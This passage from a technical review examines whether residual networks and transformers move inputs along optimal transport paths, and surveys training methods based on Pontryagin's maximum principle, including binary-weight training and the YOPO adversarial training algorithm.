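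They trained fully connected networks with five residual blocks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Some of the convolutional networks had ten blocks at a single resolution, and others had four stages of five blocks each, with the resolution falling from stage to stage. The plain networks were the same but had no skip connections. On MNIST, the residual network reached a line-shape score of 1.12 and a transport score of 0.96 with a weight decay of 0.0005. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results, with the residual network first and the plain one second. Scores for the four-stage networks are averages over the stages.

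| Blocks | Weight decay | Test accuracy (%) | Transport score | Line-shape score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 0 | 66.3 / 53.5 | 0.68 / 0.001 | 3.79 / 20.2 |
| Ten | 0.001 | 70.3 / 57.0 | 0.83 / 0.001 | 3.90 / 15.4 |
| Ten | 0.01 | 88.5 / 88.9 | 0.01 / 0.001 | 2.25 / 6.71 |
| Four stages of five | 0 | 94.1 / 89.3 | 1.00 / 0.006 | 1.40 / 4.66 |
| Four stages of five | 0.0005 | 95.2 / 92.6 | 1.00 / 0.002 | 1.21 / 3.87 |
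| Four stages of five | 0.005 | 95.5 / 92.2 | 0.76 / 0.001 | 1.70 / 3.36 |

The residual networks always have better scores than the plain ones. But the two scores do not improve together, as they would if weight decay drew the networks towards a geodesic. In the ten-block networks, a decay of 0.01 gives the straightest paths and the best accuracy, but the transport score falls from 0.68 to 0.01. The four-stage networks have a transport score of 1 without weight decay, and the most accurate of them has a lower score. The plain ten-block network with a decay of 0.01 has zigzag paths but is slightly more accurate than the residual one.

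Some of these paths are not very straight. Ten steps in unrelated directions would score about 3.2, so the residual networks with little weight decay do no better than a random walk. The score of 2.25 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.11 between steps, or an angle of about 84 degrees. The four-stage networks have straighter paths, with a score of 1.21 and an average cosine of about 0.6.

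The line-shape score doesn't measure speed either, because it gives every step the same length. On a geodesic, each of ten equal blocks would cover a tenth of the distance. In Gai and Zhang's ten-block residual network on CIFAR-100 with a decay of 0.01, the last four blocks together cover about 85% of the path length, and the first four cover less than 4%.

### Optimal paths or small steps?

A transport score of 1 is easier to get than it looks. Take two inputs a distance r apart and let the network displace them by d_1 and d_2. Exchanging their destinations raises the total cost by

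2 [ r² + (x_1 − x_2)·(d_1 − d_2) ],

which cannot be negative if neither displacement is longer than r/2. The same argument covers exchanges among more than two inputs. If no input moves further than half the distance to its nearest neighbour, the network's own pairing is optimal, whatever the directions of the moves.

Even large moves pass the test in high dimensions. The states of the ten-block networks have 8,192 coordinates. If 10,000 such inputs had independent normal coordinates and the network only added random noise with ten times their standard deviation, the transport score would almost certainly still be 1, because a random displacement is nearly perpendicular to the line between any two inputs. Real images vary in far fewer directions, which reduces the margin, but a high score is still weak evidence of an optimal path.

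A low transport score is also ambiguous. Late in training, a classifier often maps all images of a class close to a single point. Swapping the destinations of two such images then barely changes the total transport cost, so the optimal pairing within the class is nearly arbitrary. The score can therefore fall to almost zero while the total cost stays close to the minimum. This may have happened in the ten-block networks with strong weight decay.

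For a stretch of n equal layers, dividing W_2² by the network's energy avoids both problems. The energy is n Σ_l |x_{l+1} − x_l|², averaged over the inputs. The ratio is 1 only for a geodesic. A path of n random steps of equal length has a ratio of at most about 1/n, because the steps largely cancel.

Two controls would separate optimal movement from small steps. The first keeps the length of every step in the trained network but randomises its direction. If the transport score remains 1, it reflects dimension and step size rather than anything the network learned. The second trains the same network at several residual scales, with and without weight decay, and compares runs in which the inputs move equally far. If weight decay draws networks towards geodesics, the runs with weight decay should have a higher cost ratio at the same distance. Gai and Zhang computed the transport score only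 after training and compared it only with that of plain networks. That comparison mainly measures the effect of the residual connection, because a plain layer has to learn to pass on its input as well as to change it.

### Least action and the starting weights

Karkar, Ayed and colleagues (2020), in *A Principle of Least Action for the Training of Neural Networks*, measured energy as the sum of squared displacements Σ_l |x_{l+1} − x_l|² in convolutional networks with nine residual blocks and different starting weights. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks that moved their inputs less had clearly higher test accuracy.

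The paper attributes the low energy to how the weights are initialised, not to optimisation. In its explanation, small starting weights make the displacements small, and gradient descent does not change this much. In a toy task with two concentric circles of points, drawing the starting weights from a much wider distribution lowered the average test accuracy from 100% to 98% and made the paths chaotic. Adding an explicit penalty on movement raised the accuracy to 99.7%.

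They also prove that a network that solves the task with the least energy moves its inputs by an optimal transport map. Like the feedback problem, the theorem optimises over all possible maps, not just those that a given type of layer can represent. To approach such a network in practice, they add the energy to the training loss and gradually raise the weight of the original loss relative to the energy.

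| Data and network | Training images | Without the energy term (%) | With the energy term (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nine blocks | 100 | 56.4 | 70.0 |
| MNIST, nine blocks | 500 | 90.8 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10, nine blocks | 4,000 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| CIFAR-10, nine blocks | 50,000 | 91.5 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNeXt-50 | 50,000 | 73.0 | 76.1 |

The percentages are averages of the highest test accuracy during each run, so both columns overstate accuracy. On the full MNIST training set, the energy term did not help (99.3% against 99.4%). If ordinary training already found the least-energy network, adding this term would change nothing. The gains elsewhere are therefore evidence against the idea that standard residual networks are optimal in this sense, though they support using the energy as a regulariser.

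### Language models

Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, applied the line-shape score to more than 30 language models. They followed tokens through the layers on 1,200 prompts from standard benchmarks. The average score was 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in the same models with random weights.

Training therefore makes the paths straighter, but they remain far from straight. In a model with 40 layers, steps in unrelated directions would score 6.3, close to the value for random weights. A score of 4.25 would correspond to an average cosine between steps of about 0.03. In most of the trained models, the length of a token's state grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer, while with random weights the steps have about equal length. A geodesic is straight and has constant speed, so training moves these models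 towards the first property and away from the second.

Quemy (2026), in *Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth*, tests the cost and the pairing separately, one layer at a time, in two small language models, Pythia-160m with 12 layers and Pythia-410m with 24. The main measurements track each distinct token's state, averaged over a large text collection. Moving all tokens by the same vector is always optimal and accounts for most of the movement in many layers, so Quemy removes this shift first. Because exact transport costs are hard to estimate in many dimensions, he projects the states onto 16 directions. He compares 4,000 sampled tokens before a layer with another 4,000 after it and subtracts the cost due to sampling.

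In eight of the 12 layers of Pythia-160m, the movement was too small relative to the gaps between the sampled tokens to judge the cost. In three of the other four, the cost matched the minimum to within the method's 10–15% precision. In the last layer, it was 14–27% above the minimum. Pythia-410m showed no such excess in any layer that could be judged. The cost was also near the minimum over longer stretches, such as layers 3 to 9 of Pythia-160m taken together.

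Near-optimal cost does not guarantee the optimal pairing, since different pairings can cost nearly the same. Quemy compared the direction in which each token moved with the direction that the cheapest pairing prescribed. In Pythia-160m, the rank correlation was 0.41 in the first layer and 0.89 in the last. A shuffled pairing gave at most 0.16. The controls with other weights are the most informative part of the study:

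| Pythia-160m | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| After 4,000 training steps | not reported | 0.67 |
| Fully trained | 0.37 | 0.86 |

These runs used a smaller text sample, so the values for the trained model differ slightly. The untrained last layer scores 0.64 because its movement is almost exactly linear, and a linear map of this kind agrees with optimal transport by construction. Training replaces this movement with a mostly nonlinear one that agrees better, but in the first layer it reduces the agreement. The last layer has learned something close to an optimal transport map, but training does not push the network as a whole towards one. In the last layer of Pythia-410m, a linear map explains 90% of the movement, which leaves too little nonlinear movement to test.

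### Training by solving Pontryagin's equations

The method of successive approximations dates from control theory in the 1960s. It finds weights that satisfy Pontryagin's principle by repeating three steps:

- a forward pass computes the states x_t with the current weights;
- a backward pass computes the adjoints p_t;
- at each layer, new weights maximise the averaged Hamiltonian 𝔼H(x_t, p_t, θ), with x_t and p_t held fixed.

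Gradient descent shares the first two steps, but in the third it takes only a small step uphill on the Hamiltonian. The full maximisation can run in parallel across layers.

The basic method often diverges. In the earlier network with f = θ, where each layer shifts every input by the same amount, the running cost is ½λθ² and the targets lie on average a distance m to the right of the inputs. For constant θ the averaged adjoint is m − Tθ, so one iteration replaces θ by (m − Tθ)/λ. Each iteration therefore multiplies the error θ − m/(λ + T) by −T/λ. With m = T = 1 and λ = 0.1, the iterates starting from 0 are 10, −90 and 910. The method overshoots because the maximisation treats the adjoints as fixed, although they change with the weights.

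*Maximum Principle Based Algorithms for Deep Learning*, by Li, Chen, Tai and E, makes this precise. For any two weight curves θ and φ, and with the states and adjoints of θ,

J(φ) ≤ J(θ) − ∫ [ H(φ_t) − H(θ_t) ] dt + C ∫ |f(φ_t) − f(θ_t)|² dt + C ∫ |∇_xH(φ_t) − ∇_xH(θ_t)|² dt.

Increasing the Hamiltonian lowers the cost, unless the new weights change the velocity or the adjoint equation too much. The extended method therefore subtracts ρ/2 times the sum of the squares of these two changes from the Hamiltonian before maximising it. If ρ exceeds 2C, each iteration lowers the cost by at least (1 − 2C/ρ) times the gain in the Hamiltonian, and this gain tends to zero over the iterations.

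In the example, the extended method gives

θ ← θ + (p − λθ)/(λ + ρ),

where p is the averaged adjoint. This is a gradient step of size 1/(λ + ρ). It diverges for ρ below 0.45 and reaches the optimum in a single iteration for ρ = 1. For ρ = 10 it closes only about 11% of the gap each time. The choice of ρ plays the part of the step size, and a cautious choice is as slow as cautious gradient descent.

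The method is also guaranteed to converge only to solutions of an extended principle, which requires that no other weights raise the Hamiltonian by more than the penalty for changing to them. Increasing ρ makes the method more stable, but the condition then excludes fewer poor solutions. This weakens the requirement of global maximisation, which distinguishes Pontryagin's principle from the condition that the gradient be zero.

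### Results by iteration and by the clock

Li, Chen, Tai and E first fitted a sine function with a 20-layer network with five-dimensional states. With ordinary starting weights, the extended method made faster progress per iteration than gradient descent and its variants Adagrad and Adam. When all weights started at zero, close to a saddle point of the loss, the gradient methods stalled and the extended method escaped. They suggest that it may have escaped because L-BFGS, the numerical routine used for the maximisation, uses information about curvature, which would mean that the escape was not due to Pontryagin's principle.

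Li, Chen, Tai and E trained a convolutional network with seven residual layers on MNIST, using batches of 100 images. The extended method again made more progress per iteration than the gradient methods, especially early in training. But each iteration included ten rounds of L-BFGS at every layer, so the method took longer to run on a CPU. The same happened on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The researchers say the method needs a faster maximisation step to compete.

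*Deep Learning Approximation of Diffeomorphisms via Linear-Control Systems* (Scagliotti, 2021) makes the Hamiltonian easy to maximise by changing the network. Each layer computes x + hG(x)u, where h is the step size, G is a fixed nonlinear function and only u is trainable. With a quadratic penalty on u, a formula gives the Hamiltonian's maximum. But the Hamiltonian then has a single peak, as in the earlier example of E and colleagues, so maximising it excludes no solution that a gradient method would accept.

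Aghili and Mula (2020), in *Depth-Adaptive Neural Networks from the Optimal Control viewpoint*, use the method to choose the number of layers. Early iterations solve the forward and backward equations roughly, with few layers, and later iterations solve them more accurately, with more layers. Aghili and Mula prove that the method converges to a solution of the continuous problem if the accuracy increases suitably. Ordinary training keeps the number of layers fixed, so it has no step that would bring it to that solution.

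### Weights that can take only two values

Control-based training suits networks whose weights must be −1 or +1, because gradient descent cannot make small changes to such weights. *An Optimal Control Approach to Deep Learning* (Li and Hao, 2018) treats networks with a finite number of layers, where Pontryagin's principle needs an extra condition. For each state x, the set of outputs that a layer can produce by varying its weights must be convex. Ordinary linear layers meet this condition, and residual layers do after a reformulation. Continuous depth does not require it, because thin layers can alternate between two choices of weights to approximate a mixture of their effects.

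An optimal weight can violate the condition when weights are restricted to −1 and +1. Suppose one layer computes θx for the input x = 1, with loss (θ − ½)². The optimal weight is θ = 1, which gives a loss of 0.25, compared with 2.25 at θ = −1. At θ = 1 the adjoint p is −1, so the Hamiltonian pθ is larger at θ = −1, and the condition fails. The basic method alternates between the two weights forever.

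Li and Hao use the method of successive approximations without requiring Pontryagin's maximum principle to hold. Their bound on the change in the loss does not need convexity, and it leads to an update rule for each weight. They compute M, the sum over the examples of the adjoint times the state. The weight takes the sign of M if |M| is at least 2ρ, and otherwise keeps its value. In the example, any ρ above 0.5 and up to 1.5 leads to θ = 1 from either start. Since the layer is linear in its weights, M is minus the gradient of the loss. The method therefore uses the gradient, but it makes large jumps where the gradient is strong and leaves the other weights unchanged.

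Li and Hao compared the rule with BinaryConnect, an earlier method that keeps precise copies of the weights, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The training loss fell quickly to very low values. On the two harder data sets, the loss and error on new images were worse at the end, which they attribute to overfitting. The running time was similar to that of stochastic gradient descent. When they also allowed the value 0 and penalised nonzero weights, the error was similar and only 0.5–2.5% of the weights were nonzero.

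### An adversary at the first layer

Adversarial training prepares a network for inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Each training step first searches for the worst alteration of each image, usually through several gradient steps, and then updates the weights on the altered images. With 10 search steps, this takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training. *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) treats adversarial training as a game between the network, which lowers the loss, and the attacker, who raises it. In most other games in this literature, the players do not have opposed aims.

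In Pontryagin's principle for this game, the alteration η appears only in the first layer's Hamiltonian, p_1 · f_0(x + η, θ_0). The rest of the network affects the choice of η only through the adjoint p_1. The YOPO algorithm therefore computes p_1 with one full forward and backward pass, then holds it fixed while updating η several times using only the first layer. YOPO-5-3 does this five times, with three updates of η each time. The table shows results for a large residual network (Wide ResNet34) on CIFAR-10, where the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

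| Training method | Accuracy on normal images (%) | Accuracy under a 20-step attack (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0 | 0.0 | 233 |
| Adversarial, 10 full search steps | 87.3 | 47.0 | 2,713 |
| Free-8, a rival fast method | 86.3 | 47.0 | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.3 | 43.0 | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.7 | 48.0 | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 matches the standard method in less than a fifth of the time. Part of the time saved comes from training for 40 passes through the data instead of 105, but YOPO-5-3 is also about 2.2 times as fast per pass. Taking the approximation further, as YOPO-3-5 does, is faster still but loses four points of accuracy under attack.

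This is the clearest practical success among these algorithms. It comes from the structure of the adjoint equation, which also follows from the chain rule, and the algorithm still updates the weights by ordinary gradient steps. It uses neither a large number of players nor a full maximisation over the weights.

### What such algorithms reveal about ordinary training

The forward and backward equations hold exactly for every differentiable residual network, so an algorithm that solves them does not confirm that gradient descent does too. The slow running times on MNIST do not refute the model either, because they come from the computation needed for the maximisation step. The quantised method of Akman and colleagues finds nearly optimal weights for a toy Transformer but needs too much computation for larger ones, and this limit does not refute the model either.

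The comparison is informative where the two kinds of training reach different solutions. On the sine function, gradient descent stalled near a saddle point and the extended method moved on. The gradient is zero at a saddle point, but the weights there may still violate Pontryagin's principle. Any trained network can be tested for such a violation. One freezes its states and adjoints, searches for the weights of a single layer that maximise the averaged Hamiltonian, and replaces that layer's weights with them. In a network with residual scale 1/L, the loss should fall by about 1/L times the gain in the Hamiltonian, with an error of order 1/L². If the measured loss, including the regulariser, falls, the trained weights were not optimal.

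Passing the check does not show that a network is an optimal control. Every stationary point passes if the layers are linear in their weights and the penalty is quadratic, and so does every unregularised network that fits its training data exactly under a squared loss. For other networks, a large gain in the Hamiltonian would be direct evidence that gradient descent had not found an optimal control. The straightness of the paths and their transport cost cannot provide such evidence.
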